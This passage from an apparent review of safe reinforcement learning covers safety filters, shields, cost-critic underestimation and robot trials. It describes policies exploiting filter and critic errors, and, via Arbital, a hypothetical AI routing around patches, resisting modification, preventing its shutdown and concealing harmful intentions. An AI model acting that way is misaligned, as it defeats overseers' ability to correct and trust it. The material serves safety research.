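With only ten games per role, S2C's lead over early termination could easily be due to chance, though its lead over CPO is too large for that. CPO would rank first among the defenders on violations alone, but only because it crossed the field without challenging the person, who got past it every time.

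The person reached higher average peak speeds against S2C than against any other method, 2.14 metres per second when defending and 2.40 when attacking, so S2C doesn't seem to have faced an easier test. However, the physical trials left out the filtered baselines, so they can't show whether S2C did better because it had a filter or because it was trained with one.

### Cost estimates that are too low

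A constrained policy can exploit errors in its own safety estimate without any opponent. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 1, and a cost critic's estimate for each is too high or too low by 0.3 with equal probability. The estimates are correct on average. But if the algorithm picks the action with the lower estimate, that estimate is 0.7 unless both errors are upward, which happens a quarter of the time. Its average is

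0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 1.3 = 0.85.

With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 0.7. In general, if the errors ε average zero, then

E[min over a of (Q_C(s, a) + ε)] ≤ min over a of Q_C(s, a),

where Q_C(s, a) is the true future cost of action a in state s. The more options the algorithm can compare, the more likely it is to find one whose cost looks too low.

The error also spreads to earlier states, because the critic learns the cost of each state partly from its own estimate for the next state. If every step lowered the estimate by 0.15 and the discount factor were 0.99, the total error could approach 15, more than half of a typical cost budget of 25.

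Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, argue that underestimating cost is a major cause of violations during constrained training. They tested Constrained Policy Optimization and the PID Lagrangian method by comparing the critics' estimates with true costs, calculated by averaging 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both methods consistently and substantially underestimated the cost across several simulated environments.

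A Lagrange multiplier offers partial protection because it responds to the measured cost, but it does so only after violations have occurred. A higher multiplier also pushes the policy harder towards actions with a low estimated cost, including those whose estimates are wrong.

#### A memory of dangerous states

Gao and colleagues' remedy, MICE (Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation), stores unsafe states that the agent has visited and adds an extra cost near them. It finds the ten stored states closest to the current one and calculates

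extra cost = √(Σ 0.001 / (distance² + 0.001)).

Before rescaling, the extra cost is about 2.3 if all ten are at a distance of 0.03 and about 0.33 if they are all at 0.3. A weight on the extra cost rises when the critic's estimates are below the measured costs and falls when they are above. The weight also fades as training continues, which is a requirement of the proof that the estimates converge.

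Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, with six training runs each. MICE had fewer violations than the comparison methods and similar or better reward. On the running tasks, its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. The critic's bias moved close to zero.

Adding a fixed constant to the cost estimate worked less well. It lowered the reward, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. This makes sense because adding the same amount to every action's cost doesn't change which action has the lowest estimated cost, so the correction has to be larger where the danger is greater.

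Another common remedy is to train two critics and use the higher estimate. In the example above, this raises the average of the lowest estimate from 0.85 to about 1.04 with two actions, but with ten actions that average is still only about 0.73. Gao and colleagues found in their tests that two critics reduced the bias without removing it. They attribute the remaining bias to correlation between the networks, which can make both wrong in the same direction.

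MICE doesn't guarantee safe training either. Its bound on violations is the bound for Constrained Policy Optimization minus the accumulated extra cost, and the original bound can be too loose to rule anything out.

Li and colleagues found a similar bias in off-policy methods. On navigation tasks where costs are rare, the critics underestimated costs early in training, when the agents also exceeded their budgets. Limiting the cost of exploration made little difference on these tasks, and Li and colleagues conclude that underestimation was the main bottleneck. The timing alone doesn't prove this, because untrained agents break rules for other reasons too. The MICE experiments are stronger evidence, since they changed the estimates and the violations fell.

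### Errors in learned filters

Learned filters can have the same bias. In *FAITH*, the critic estimates the worst harm that will follow an action. Its training target is the larger of the current harm and the lowest harm it predicts for any action at the next step. Because that lowest prediction is a minimum over noisy estimates, the filter may underestimate harm and accept actions that are too dangerous.

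Training data can also make a safety filter less reliable. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) points out that a filter's critic often learns from a policy that optimizes only for safety. If that policy never grasps a bag, the critic has little basis for judging whether a robot can safely drag the bag across a table, yet it must check this kind of action at deployment.

*FAITH* directly tests whether a policy can learn to defeat a finished filter. In one task, an object moves along a line and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward is highest at a distance of 2, so the policy gains by pushing against the limit. The researchers froze the filter and trained a new policy through it. The system stayed safe in 99.98 per cent of runs that began in a state where safety was possible, and in every run of the car task, so the policy learned almost no ways to exploit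 the filter. This result is encouraging but limited, because there were only three training runs per task and the researchers chose the safest of each run's last three saved versions.

Two small changes to the filter made it less safe. Its critic normally learns partly from episodes in which a backup policy takes control. Without these episodes, the average safety rate on the line task fell to 84 per cent, with large differences between runs. The researchers also replaced the network that corrects actions with a search through 1,025 random actions for the nearest one the critic accepted. Safety on the car task then fell from 100 to 97 per cent. A direct search may be more likely to find an action that the critic wrongly accepts, but the test doesn't show that this caused the drop.

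Weakening the filter's safety penalty caused the most severe failure. The correction network minimises the squared size of the correction plus λ times the predicted harm above the limit. Suppose the highest safe acceleration for a car is −4 and the predicted harm rises by 1 for each unit above it. The network then lowers any proposal by at most λ/2. With λ = 4, it changes a proposal of 0 to −2, which is still unsafe, and a policy can get a higher acceleration through by proposing a higher one. With λ = 30, the network can lower a proposal by up to 15, so it changes 0 to −4, which is safe. On the line task, 99.99 per cent of runs stayed safe with half the normal maximum penalty, but only 0.01 per cent did with a quarter of it.

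#### Shields built from data

An agent that chooses among many actions can also exploit a shield that relies on estimated probabilities. Suppose 50 actions each fail 10 per cent of the time and designers have tried each one 20 times. About six of them (50 × 0.9²⁰) will have no recorded failures. A shield that uses the recorded failure rates as its estimates will treat all six as perfectly safe, and the agent can pick whichever earns the most reward.

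*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a shield by planning for the worst model consistent with the data. After 20 tries without a failure, for example, a 95 per cent confidence limit still allows a failure risk of about 14 per cent. The shield is safe with high confidence and becomes less restrictive as data accumulate.

In practice, statistical errors don't always cause many extra violations. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested 21 configurations 100 times each. In most environments, agents with a learned shield had about as many violations as agents whose shield used the true model.

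#### When the model is confidently wrong

Some filters learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state from camera images and other observations, and use it to estimate safety. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained such a model for a simulated car on normal ground. They added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Two existing filters that adapt to uncertainty failed to prevent a collision. One checks for disagreement between several networks, but the networks all made the same wrong prediction. The other checks whether the safety estimate is consistent with its own training target, but the two can be consistent even when both are based on the same faulty model.

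Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the sensors observe next. When the error grows, their filter checks a wider range of possible states and uses the lowest safety estimate among them. The filter braked or steered early enough to avoid the obstacle. The method has no formal safety guarantee, and it can react only after the model has made an error.

Disturbing the sensors can have a similar effect. In tests with a real robot arm, delayed observations made existing filters much less effective. The tests involved no attacker, but an opponent who could cause such errors might exploit the filters.

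### The nearest unblocked strategy

Even a perfect safety estimate doesn't help if the rule leaves something out. In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an optimiser blocked from one bad solution will tend to find the most similar solution that the rule doesn't cover.

The article describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. When it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. When the programmers add a penalty for this, the AI switches to cocaine. When they penalise all listed drugs, it starts to look for a new one. After they ban it from forcing any psychoactive drug on people, it plans to build a separate machine that administers heroin, then to pay humans to do so, and then to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. Each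 patch seems to work until the AI discovers more options. Eventually the AI is too capable for the programmers to change it against its will, and it finds a way to make people's brains produce opiates.

The pattern arises because plans with nearly the same effect as the banned plan will also score highly, while the penalty covers only the plans that the programmers managed to describe. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* makes the same argument about both added constraints and modified rewards.

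The argument applies only when the system searches for whatever achieves its goal, the possible actions are too varied for people to check, and the goal fails to capture everything people care about. In noughts and crosses, people can check every square, so banning the centre leaves no disguised equivalent of that move. Chess has too many positions to check, but its definition of winning is exact, so a chess program doesn't need an endless series of patches.

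In the discussion below the article, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees that maximising a goal with improvised exceptions looks hopeless. But he sees this as a reason to avoid AI systems that pursue explicitly defined goals, and expects sensible developers to try other designs. Yudkowsky replies that advanced systems will probably still maximise something over a wide range of options. They therefore disagree about whether future systems will meet the conditions. The article offers a thought experiment and an analogy with people who obey only the letter of a law, but no measurements of AI systems.

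#### Applying the argument to both approaches

The two-machine example shows that searching only among permitted solutions doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose engineers see the controller overload the circuit with (2, 2), and forbid only that action and everything within 0.1 kilowatts of it. A constrained search then returns (1.9, 2) or (2.1, 2), each with a score of −0.01. Projection moves (2, 2) to a point on the edge of the forbidden area. All these actions draw about 4 kilowatts, twice what the circuit can carry.

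If each repair retrains the policy for reward, fixing one loophole can lead the policy to exploit another. Formal verification can find remaining violations of the written rule, but not harms that the rule omits. A repair that changes only a few actions is less likely to create a new loophole, because it doesn't retrain the policy for reward.

Even a reasonable rule can be exploited. In the touchdown game, the robot that approaches faster is at fault in a collision, so a robot could in principle win by stopping suddenly in front of its opponent. It would obey the rule while causing the kind of accident the rule is meant to prevent.

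Arbital recommends that AI systems choose from strategies that people have actively approved, rather than from any that people haven't forbidden. This gives some support to searching only among safe solutions, and to the related argument against generating harmful plans at all, but only if "safe" means approved. A constrained MDP limits only the harms in its cost function, so the agent can cause other harms without penalty. MICE adds its extra penalty only near dangers that the agent has already encountered. A shield is closer to an approved list because it allows only actions that its model shows to be safe, but it too covers only the dangers in its specification.

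Approved lists can hurt performance. If engineers allowed only the tested action (1, 1) on the circuit, the controller would score −10 and never discover the safe action that scores −3.6. Cao and Bansal saw a similar problem with a simulated robot arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. A filter that treated unfamiliar states as unsafe had the fewest failures when conditions changed, but it intervened so often that the arm frequently stalled before finishing the task.

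## What each approach reveals about dangerous options

Engineers can write safety rules only for dangers they know about, so they also need ways to discover new dangers. Both approaches produce records that can help, though all of these records are easy to misread. Correcting actions produces a log of unsafe proposals, and searching among safe solutions produces cost estimates and multipliers.

### Proposals and interventions

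The most detailed record pairs each proposed action with the action the filter executed, which avoids the ambiguity that action aliasing causes. But it doesn't always show what the policy would gain by breaking the rule. In the two-machine example, an unconstrained policy proposes (2, 2) because that action has the highest score. A policy trained behind the projection filter may propose (1.2, 2.8), which would score −6.4 without the filter, worse than the −3.6 of the best safe action. The policy proposes it because the filter will change it, so the log shows that the policy relies on the filter, but it doesn't show any advantage in overloading the circuit. To tell these cases apart, an auditor has to know how engineers trained the policy.

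The intervention rate is easier to collect but harder to interpret. Suppose one policy proposes 100 unsafe actions in 10,000 steps and its filter catches them all. Another proposes 1,000 unsafe actions in the same number of steps and its filter catches only 100. Both systems have an intervention rate of 1 per cent, but the second carries out 900 unsafe actions. An auditor could find the difference by checking a random sample of the actions that passed. In a sample of 500, the first system would have no unsafe actions and the second about 45. The auditor would need a way of judging safety that doesn't share the filter's errors.

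Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) show in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* how a shield can miss hazards after the machine changes. They trained five policies to steer a simulated vehicle past ten obstacles, with a shield that kept the vehicle farther from each obstacle than its braking distance. They then changed the vehicle's mass, braking force and acceleration, and tested each policy for 100 episodes per setting.

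If the brakes are worn, as in the earlier example, a shield that still uses the old braking force will allow actions that lead to a crash, and the log will record them as safe. In the tests, collisions happened mainly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy. Giving the shield the correct values eliminated the collisions. With weak brakes, it also made the shield intervene more often, so the higher intervention rate was a sign of a better shield.

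A high intervention rate doesn't necessarily mean that the policy performs badly. Lighter vehicles and those with stronger acceleration triggered more interventions, but their rewards and goal-reaching rates were similar or higher. Stolz and colleagues found that the median reward was a better indicator of poor performance in most settings. They still recommend combining several measures, since an agent can earn a high reward in ways its designers didn't intend.

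The rate also depends on where engineers set the filter's threshold. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), an analysis of robotic manipulation, therefore recommends reporting intervention figures with the detector's specification and calibration data. Without these, a fall in the rate could mean either that the policy improved or that someone relaxed the threshold.

### Masks, cost estimates and multipliers

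A policy network gives each action a score and turns the scores into probabilities. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2020) shows that masking an action makes the gradient on its score zero, so training never adjusts that score directly. Suppose engineers remove a mask and find that the policy accelerates towards a wall half the time. That probability comes from the network's starting weights and from what it learned about other actions and states, so it isn't evidence that the policy learned to prefer accelerating there. If engineers add the mask only after training, they can record the probabilities before masking to see what the policy would have done without it.

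Masking can also leave the network unable to recognise where an action is forbidden. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, using the exploration games Craftax and MiniHack, where some actions, such as descending a staircase, are possible in only a few places. Their masks remove impossible actions and catastrophic ones, such as walking into lava. With exact masks, the network's internal features in states where an action was allowed correlated at about 0.8 with those in states where it was forbidden. When they also trained the network to predict which actions were allowed, the correlation fell to about 0.4. The agent could then use its own predictions as a mask, scoring 43.2 compared with 43.9 with exact masks. An auditor can also check the predictions against the true rules.

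Letting the agent try forbidden actions and learn from the results also has a drawback. If an action fails everywhere the agent has been, training lowers its probability in similar places the agent hasn't reached yet, including the one place where it is needed. For a simplified policy with n actions, Zabounidis and colleagues prove that the action's probability in that place is at most e^(−K)/n, where K is the total downward push from training elsewhere. With ten actions and K = 5, the agent would try to descend the staircase less than 0.07 per cent of the time when it first arrived. A low probability for a dangerous action may likewise be a side effect of training elsewhere, so it does not by itself show that the network has learned that the action is dangerous.

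Constrained methods instead produce a cost critic, which estimates the future cost of any action, including those the agent never takes. But the estimate combines probability and severity, so 0.1 could mean a 10 per cent chance of a scratch that costs 1 or a 0.1 per cent chance of a crash that costs 100. The critic also tends to underestimate the cost of the actions the policy chooses, as the previous section explained.

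A Lagrange multiplier shows how strongly the safety constraint limits the reward. It doesn't show where the danger is, unless the method learns a separate multiplier for each state. A multiplier of zero is as ambiguous as a low intervention rate, because the most rewarding policy may be safe or the cost function may leave out the harm that policy does. A single reading is also unreliable because the multiplier can oscillate, so an auditor would need its history and the measured costs.

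### Learning from catastrophes

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) builds a shield entirely from past catastrophic actions. Whenever an agent takes such an action, the method, ShieldPPO, stores the state and action in a table and from then on masks that action in that state. The table doesn't depend on the agent's goal, so it can also be used by other agents and in later tasks.

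The researchers tested the method on a grid where the agent has to reach a goal and sometimes meets lava. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1,000 for stepping into lava. About 94 per cent of episodes contain no lava, but there are about 2 × 10²⁵ possible arrangements of it. The agent can't see the lava and receives only a code for the arrangement, so it can't use what it learned about one lava tile to avoid another. The researchers wanted each lava tile to represent a different type of accident.

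Over five runs, ShieldPPO was the only algorithm that reliably learned the best route. It never repeated a mistake, as its design guarantees, whereas every other algorithm repeated at least one within 200 episodes. One cautious method made fewer mistakes overall, but only because it almost never moved. When ten agents shared a table, they learned the best route about ten times faster than agents with separate tables, and made fewer mistakes as a group. With 100 possible mistakes, ten agents with separate tables could make up to 1,000 in total, but ten agents sharing a table could make at most 100.

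The table records only accidents that have already happened, so it blocks only exact repeats, whereas MICE's memory of unsafe states also raises the estimated cost of similar states. Shperberg and colleagues acknowledge three strong assumptions: the environment is discrete, the table fits in memory, and the agent learns immediately which action was the catastrophic one. That action is hard to identify when, as with the car and the wall, the mistake comes long before the crash. They suggest using a simulator to work backwards from the accident, or having experts investigate it as they do in aviation.

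#### Estimating how close danger is

*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) uses past failures to inform the agent about danger without blocking any actions. After each episode, the method labels every state with the number of steps from that state until the agent reached an unsafe one. A network learns to predict the distribution of this number, and the policy receives the prediction as an extra input.

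Suppose an agent has a 20 per cent chance of failure from each of two states, after 2 steps from one and after 30 from the other. Without discounting, a cost critic gives both states a value of 0.2. The distribution of failure times also shows how long the agent has to react.

The method works with existing constrained algorithms. The table shows its effect on Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), averaged over five training runs. Performance means average return, except in the driving task, where it is the success rate. Harm means the number of dropped pens, the total cost of collisions while driving, or the cost per 100 steps in the last two tasks.

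| Task | Performance, CPO alone | Performance, with predictions | Harm in training, CPO alone | Harm in training, with predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 4,154 | 7,176 | 6,667 | 4,797 |
| Driving in traffic | 9% | 47% | 2,715 | 1,997 |
| Reaching a goal among hazards | 6.25 | 11.63 | 1.61 | 1.49 |
| Pressing buttons among hazards | 0.91 | 2.21 | 1.64 | 1.53 |

Performance improved much more than safety in the last two tasks, and the driving results varied widely between runs. Mani and colleagues attribute the improvement to agents being less overcautious. In a small grid world with water, an agent that received no safety information treated every state as risky after its early accidents and ended up moving back and forth near the start. An agent that knew its distance from the water explored further and learned to reach the goal.

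They also tested whether the full distribution was necessary. Giving the policy only the expected likelihood of failure under its current behaviour didn't help, probably because CPO's cost critic already contains that information. A distribution learned only from the current policy's runs helped, but less than one learned from a wider range of past policies. Predictions learned in the button task also sped up learning in the goal task.

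An auditor could use the predictions to map dangerous places, but the map depends on how earlier agents behaved. If those agents always drove straight at a wall, a state 40 metres from it will look dangerous even if a better driver could easily stop. The method can also miss distant dangers. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long single-track road that leads to an unsafe state. The start of the road looks safe because the unsafe state is many steps away, but an agent there can no longer avoid reaching it.

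#### Finding out why a safeguard failed

Stored failures can show what is wrong with a safeguard. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézenec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) trained a safety policy in simulation, then let another policy learn to reach goals. The safety policy took over when critics estimated that it might take too long to return the system to a safe state, or that the system might come too close to a limit.

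In twelve runs with a cart balancing a pole, the system made between 0 and 27 mistakes per run. In nine runs with a simulated drone, it made at most 7. A system trained in the ordinary way made far more mistakes on both tasks, but reached 98 per cent of the goals on the cart task, compared with about 70 per cent for the safer system.

The safety policy was in control at the end of every failed cart episode, so the system had detected the danger but switched too late. In a typical case, the critics' estimates differed widely just before the failure, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in those states. The number of failures also depended strongly on which pretrained safety policy the researchers used. They propose switching earlier when the critics' estimates differ and continuing to train the safety policy during exploration.

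The intervention rate alone couldn't have led to this diagnosis, because it doesn't show when the safety policy took over or how reliable its estimates were. Stricter switching thresholds were an easier fix and eliminated mistakes in every run, but the agent then reached very few goals.

### When safety prevents learning

A shield built from data needs information about risky actions, but blocking those actions stops the agent from collecting that information. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* studies this conflict in five small simulated environments. The shield is given the possible outcomes but has to estimate their probabilities. By default, it updates its model every 1,000 episodes and targets a risk below 5 per cent over the next 100 steps.

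The model gives each action's risk as a range. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent. If the agent has tried action A 1,000 times and action B twice, the range might be 28 to 32 per cent for A and 1 to 60 per cent for B. A cautious shield, which uses the upper end of each range, blocks both, although B's true risk may be below the limit. A list of blocked actions would make A and B look equally dangerous, but the ranges show that A is a known risk and B is mostly unexplored. An optimistic shield, which uses the lower end, would allow B, so the agent could learn more about it.

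Under a cautious shield, the agent may never gather the data that would show B is safe. The method therefore lets the agent ignore the shield on 5 per cent of steps and choose at random from all actions. When the researchers limited these random choices to actions the shield allowed, the agent stopped exploring once it had found an acceptable route, which kept it from finding better ones in two environments. However, unrestricted exploration is risky because nothing blocks an unsafe action on the unshielded steps.

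One of these environments rewards the agent for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing into it. Without a shield, the final policy earned 30.35 but was unsafe in 99.2 per cent of episodes. A shield with the true probabilities reduced unsafe episodes to 4.5 per cent and the reward to 19.86. The learned shield was about as safe, at 3.9 per cent, but the reward was only 8.27. Not knowing the true probabilities therefore reduced the reward by more than half at a similar level of risk.

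A more cautious shield doesn't always make the final policy safer. In an aircraft task, the agent found a mediocre route early, and the shield kept it there because the shield had little data about the alternatives. An optimistic shield gave the agent more chances to find a safer route. Updating the shield more often, every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000, raised the reward from 57 to 79 in one environment, but in another it lowered the reward from 5 to −11 and roughly doubled the share of unsafe episodes.

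A shield also reveals nothing about dangers beyond its horizon. In one task, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but riskier one, then followed its choice for 100 steps. Shields that checked up to 75 steps ahead allowed the riskier road, and 40.1 per cent of episodes were unsafe. No episodes were unsafe when the shield checked 100 steps ahead.

### Trying risky behaviour in a learned model

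An agent can learn about some risks without taking them in the real environment. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start with a cautious policy from a simulator or existing data. Their method, SOOPER, trains a more ambitious policy inside a learned model of the environment and uses the cautious policy as a fallback in the real environment.

Before each real action, SOOPER adds up the cost so far, the expected cost of following the cautious policy after the action, and a penalty for the model's uncertainty. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over. Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 4, and the expected future cost is 3. If the uncertainty penalty is 2, the total is 9 and the ambitious policy may act. In an unfamiliar place, the penalty might be 4, which brings the total to 11, so the cautious policy acts instead. As the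 agent collects data, the penalty shrinks and SOOPER allows more actions.

Inside the model, the ambitious policy may try actions that would trigger the fallback. The simulated episode then ends, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned from there. If that estimate is 20 and another safe route earns 35, the agent learns to take the other route. It also receives a bonus for visiting places where the model's predictions are uncertain, so its real runs produce useful data.

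Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is already safe and that the model's uncertainty estimates cover the true dynamics. In five simulated tasks where the dynamics differed from those the cautious policy had trained on, SOOPER stayed within its budget throughout and earned at least about as much reward as any other method that did so. Wendl and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled race car to drive past three tyres to a goal. Over five runs, its reward roughly doubled while its cost stayed within the limit.

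Designers could list risky options without anyone trying them by logging every simulated plan that triggers the fallback. But the simulated episode stops when the fallback takes over, so the log wouldn't show how bad the outcome would have been. The list would also reflect the model's errors. The working version of SOOPER measures uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree, and in Cao and Bansal's slippery-floor test, all the networks in such a group made the same wrong prediction.

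### Whether to generate dangerous options at all

These studies treat knowledge of danger as useful. Stored accidents improved ShieldPPO's results, and Pecqueux-Guézenec and colleagues learned from failed episodes why their safeguard was late. Agents that never meet a danger may not learn to avoid it. When Carr and colleagues suddenly switched off the shield that agents had trained with, the agents often broke the rule.

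Yudkowsky objects to producing this knowledge by running a computation that searches for ways to hurt its designers and then relying on blocking what it finds. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* rules this out for sufficiently advanced AI, proposing that "the human operators and the AGI [artificial general intelligence] should never come into conflict". Blocking works only if the designers have anticipated every strategy the search might consider, and a very capable search may consider strategies that no person would think of. Even if the search finds nothing, the designers have taken a needless risk and wasted computing power.

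Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* illustrates the alternatives with internet access. Directing an AI means building it so that it would use the internet well. Limiting it means building it so that it doesn't think about or act in areas where its designers haven't yet made it safe, even if someone connects it. Opposing it means cutting off the connection and hoping it can't find another way out. The principle allows opposition only as a backup.

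By this standard, a filter in front of a policy trained only for reward is opposition if the filter is the main safeguard. Searching only among safe solutions is closer to directing or limiting, but it doesn't automatically satisfy the principle, because a constrained optimiser can exploit errors in its cost critic, so its search may also work against the safeguard.

The non-adversarial principle doesn't rule out filters or the records they produce. Arbital compares backup measures to the concrete containment shell of a nuclear power plant, which engineers build even though they intend the core never to melt down. The disagreement is over how to respond when the filter intervenes. Alshiekh and colleagues treat interventions as a normal part of how the system works. Under the non-adversarial principle, an attempt to do something harmful should surprise the designers and lead them to look for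 the assumption that failed.

Not every search for dangerous behaviour conflicts with the principle. Arbital accepts a search if its designers wouldn't mind it succeeding. A falsifier, such as the one Boetius and Leue use to find situations where a policy fails, seems to pass this test, because success produces a report for engineers. An unconstrained policy behind a filter fails it, because success means a harmful action gets through. SOOPER is harder to classify. Its risky attempts take place in a model and end when the fallback would take over, but training also encourages the policy to find high-reward plans that don't trigger the fallback. If the uncertainty estimate is wrong, some of those plans may be dangerous.

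According to Arbital, nobody knows how to implement the principle in general. An AI told to fetch coffee has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. If designers make it want a shutdown button to exist, it may still want nobody to press it. If they make it want people's decision to take effect, it may try to influence the decision. Keeping it from thinking about the button at all is also difficult, because an accurate model of the world would include the button.

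The experiments can measure how much a record of past danger helps and how many accidents or how much lost reward come with it. They can't settle the dispute over advanced AI, because their agents choose grid moves or motor commands and can't tamper with their safeguards or persuade anyone to remove them. More capable systems may also be harder to audit, because penalising a system for expressing harmful intentions can teach it to conceal them. A more relevant test would give two equally capable agents a way to interfere with their safeguards. One would train for reward alone behind a filter, and the other would train only on approved options. Researchers would compare how often each tried to get around its safeguard.

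## Trials on robots and systems in service

Physical machines have sensor noise, delays and wear that a simulator may leave out. Trials on robots test policies and filters under these conditions, but usually in only a few runs. Systems in service run for years and meet rare emergencies, although operators don't run them as experiments.

### A quadrotor on a figure-eight course

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained five policies in simulation and flew them on a Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor. The quadrotor had to fly a figure-eight course twice in 15 seconds while staying within 0.95 metres of the centre along each horizontal axis and obeying limits on speed and tilt. The course extended beyond the position limit, so a safe flight had to cut off the ends of the figure eight.

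Two of the policies trained without a filter. One received no penalty for breaking a limit, and the other lost 1 point each time, the most it could earn in a step. The other three trained with a predictive filter, and each correction the filter made brought a penalty equal to a weight times the correction's squared size. Their training episodes began only in states from which the filter could find a safe plan. Each of the five policies then made five real flights with the filter on.

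| Training | Return in flight | Jerkiness in flight | Training steps that broke a limit (%) | Computing time per training step (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 263.5 | 237.3 | 47.7 | 14.4 |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 311.7 | 143.8 | 14.3 | 14.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 314.2 | 234.8 | 11.9 | 16.4 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 | 6.3 | 16.4 |
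| Filter, correction weight 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 | 2.7 | 16.1 |

The return (at most 375) and the jerkiness, which measures how quickly the commands changed, come from the real flights. The last two columns come from training in the simulator. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues give no violation rate for the flights, so the fall from 47.7 to 2.7 per cent applies only to safety during training.

The policy trained with neither a filter nor a penalty flew worst, because it had never learned to work with the filter. But a simple penalty for violations removed most of this disadvantage. The best filtered policy had a return only 1.4 per cent higher than the penalised one, and its commands were 39 per cent jerkier. The filtered policy with the fewest training violations did slightly worse than the penalised policy on both measures. On this task, the filter therefore helped mainly by preventing violations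 during training. That benefit varied between runs, with standard deviations of 12.8 percentage points for the penalised policy and 3.0 for the filtered policy with the fewest violations.

Some violations remained because the filter could slightly exceed a limit when no plan met every limit. The simulator also varied the dynamics and added noise. For the real flights, the team measured how far the quadrotor strayed from the model's predictions and found many outliers. They set the filter to allow for errors up to only about 40 per cent of the largest one measured, so its formal guarantee didn't cover every error they had seen.

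The filter added about 2 milliseconds to training steps that otherwise took about 14. In a simpler simulation, which left out the quadrotor's internal software, the filter made each step take about five times as long. Policies trained with it needed 2.5 times fewer steps to reach a good return, but still took about twice as much computing.

The simpler simulation also showed how much a policy can depend on its filter. With a correction weight of 1, the average return was 214 out of 250 with the filter on and 31 with it off. With a weight of 10, the average was 211 either way, but the policy still broke limits without the filter.

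The team also tried Constrained Policy Optimization in simulation, but it didn't learn the task, so the flights compared filtered training against training with a penalty, not against a search confined to safe policies. The quadruped trials against a person, described earlier, did include constrained policies.

### A small car avoiding obstacles

Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, tested a shield on a physical model car about half a metre long. The car's policy had learned to drive in simulation without a shield. The shield works as follows:

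1. It computes a set containing every state the car could reach in the next two seconds, whatever speed and steering commands it receives.
2. It finds the commands that could take the car into an obstacle detected by the car's laser scanner.
3. It carries out the safe command closest to the one the policy proposed.

The team recorded real drives and set limits on model and sensor error that covered all the recorded behaviour. This is a stricter choice than the one for the quadrotor, but a later drive could still exceed the limits if, for example, the tyres wore down.

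The car crashed into an obstacle without the shield, but avoided it and reached its goal when the shield was on. The demonstration shows that the method can run on a real car, but it doesn't give a failure rate. Finding the nearest safe command took 0.14 seconds on average. In that time, the car travels 7 centimetres at its top speed of half a metre per second, while a full-sized car at 100 kilometres an hour would travel almost 4 metres.

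Kochdumper and colleagues also ran a faster version in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. The policy collided in 10 of them without the shield and in none with it. The car reached its goal in 1,925 scenarios with the shield, up from 1,907 without it. Adding a shield after training didn't reduce performance here, perhaps because the policy was already rarely unsafe.

### The Simplex architecture

Long before engineers used neural networks as controllers, they faced a similar problem: how to install better control software on a running machine without risking an accident if the new software had a fault. The Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, solves this with two controllers, a complex one that performs well but may contain errors and a simple one that performs less well but is easier to verify. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the simple controller before it is too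 late for that controller to keep the machine safe.

In the example of the car approaching a wall, the complex controller could be a neural network and the simple one full braking. Engineers have to verify the braking, the stopping-distance calculation and the switch, but not the neural network. They can replace the network without repeating the safety proof, as long as the car's dynamics stay the same.

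Kochdumper and colleagues classify Simplex as action replacement. They point out that the replacement can differ greatly from the original action, which might prevent the system from completing its task. This matters less if the simple controller takes over only in rare emergencies, as in the US Air Force's ground collision system, where the pilot fills the role of the complex controller.

### Ground collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

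The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. Pilots can crash an undamaged aircraft if they lose consciousness in a tight turn or lose track of which way is up. According to Edwards Air Force Base, 34 such accidents involving US Air Force F-16s killed 24 people between 1992 and 2004.

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the F-16 already had six warning systems, but its accident rate hadn't changed. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and the systems often annoyed conscious pilots by warning too early, so some ignored them or switched them off. Auto GCAS therefore had to act without the pilot and avoid unnecessary interventions.

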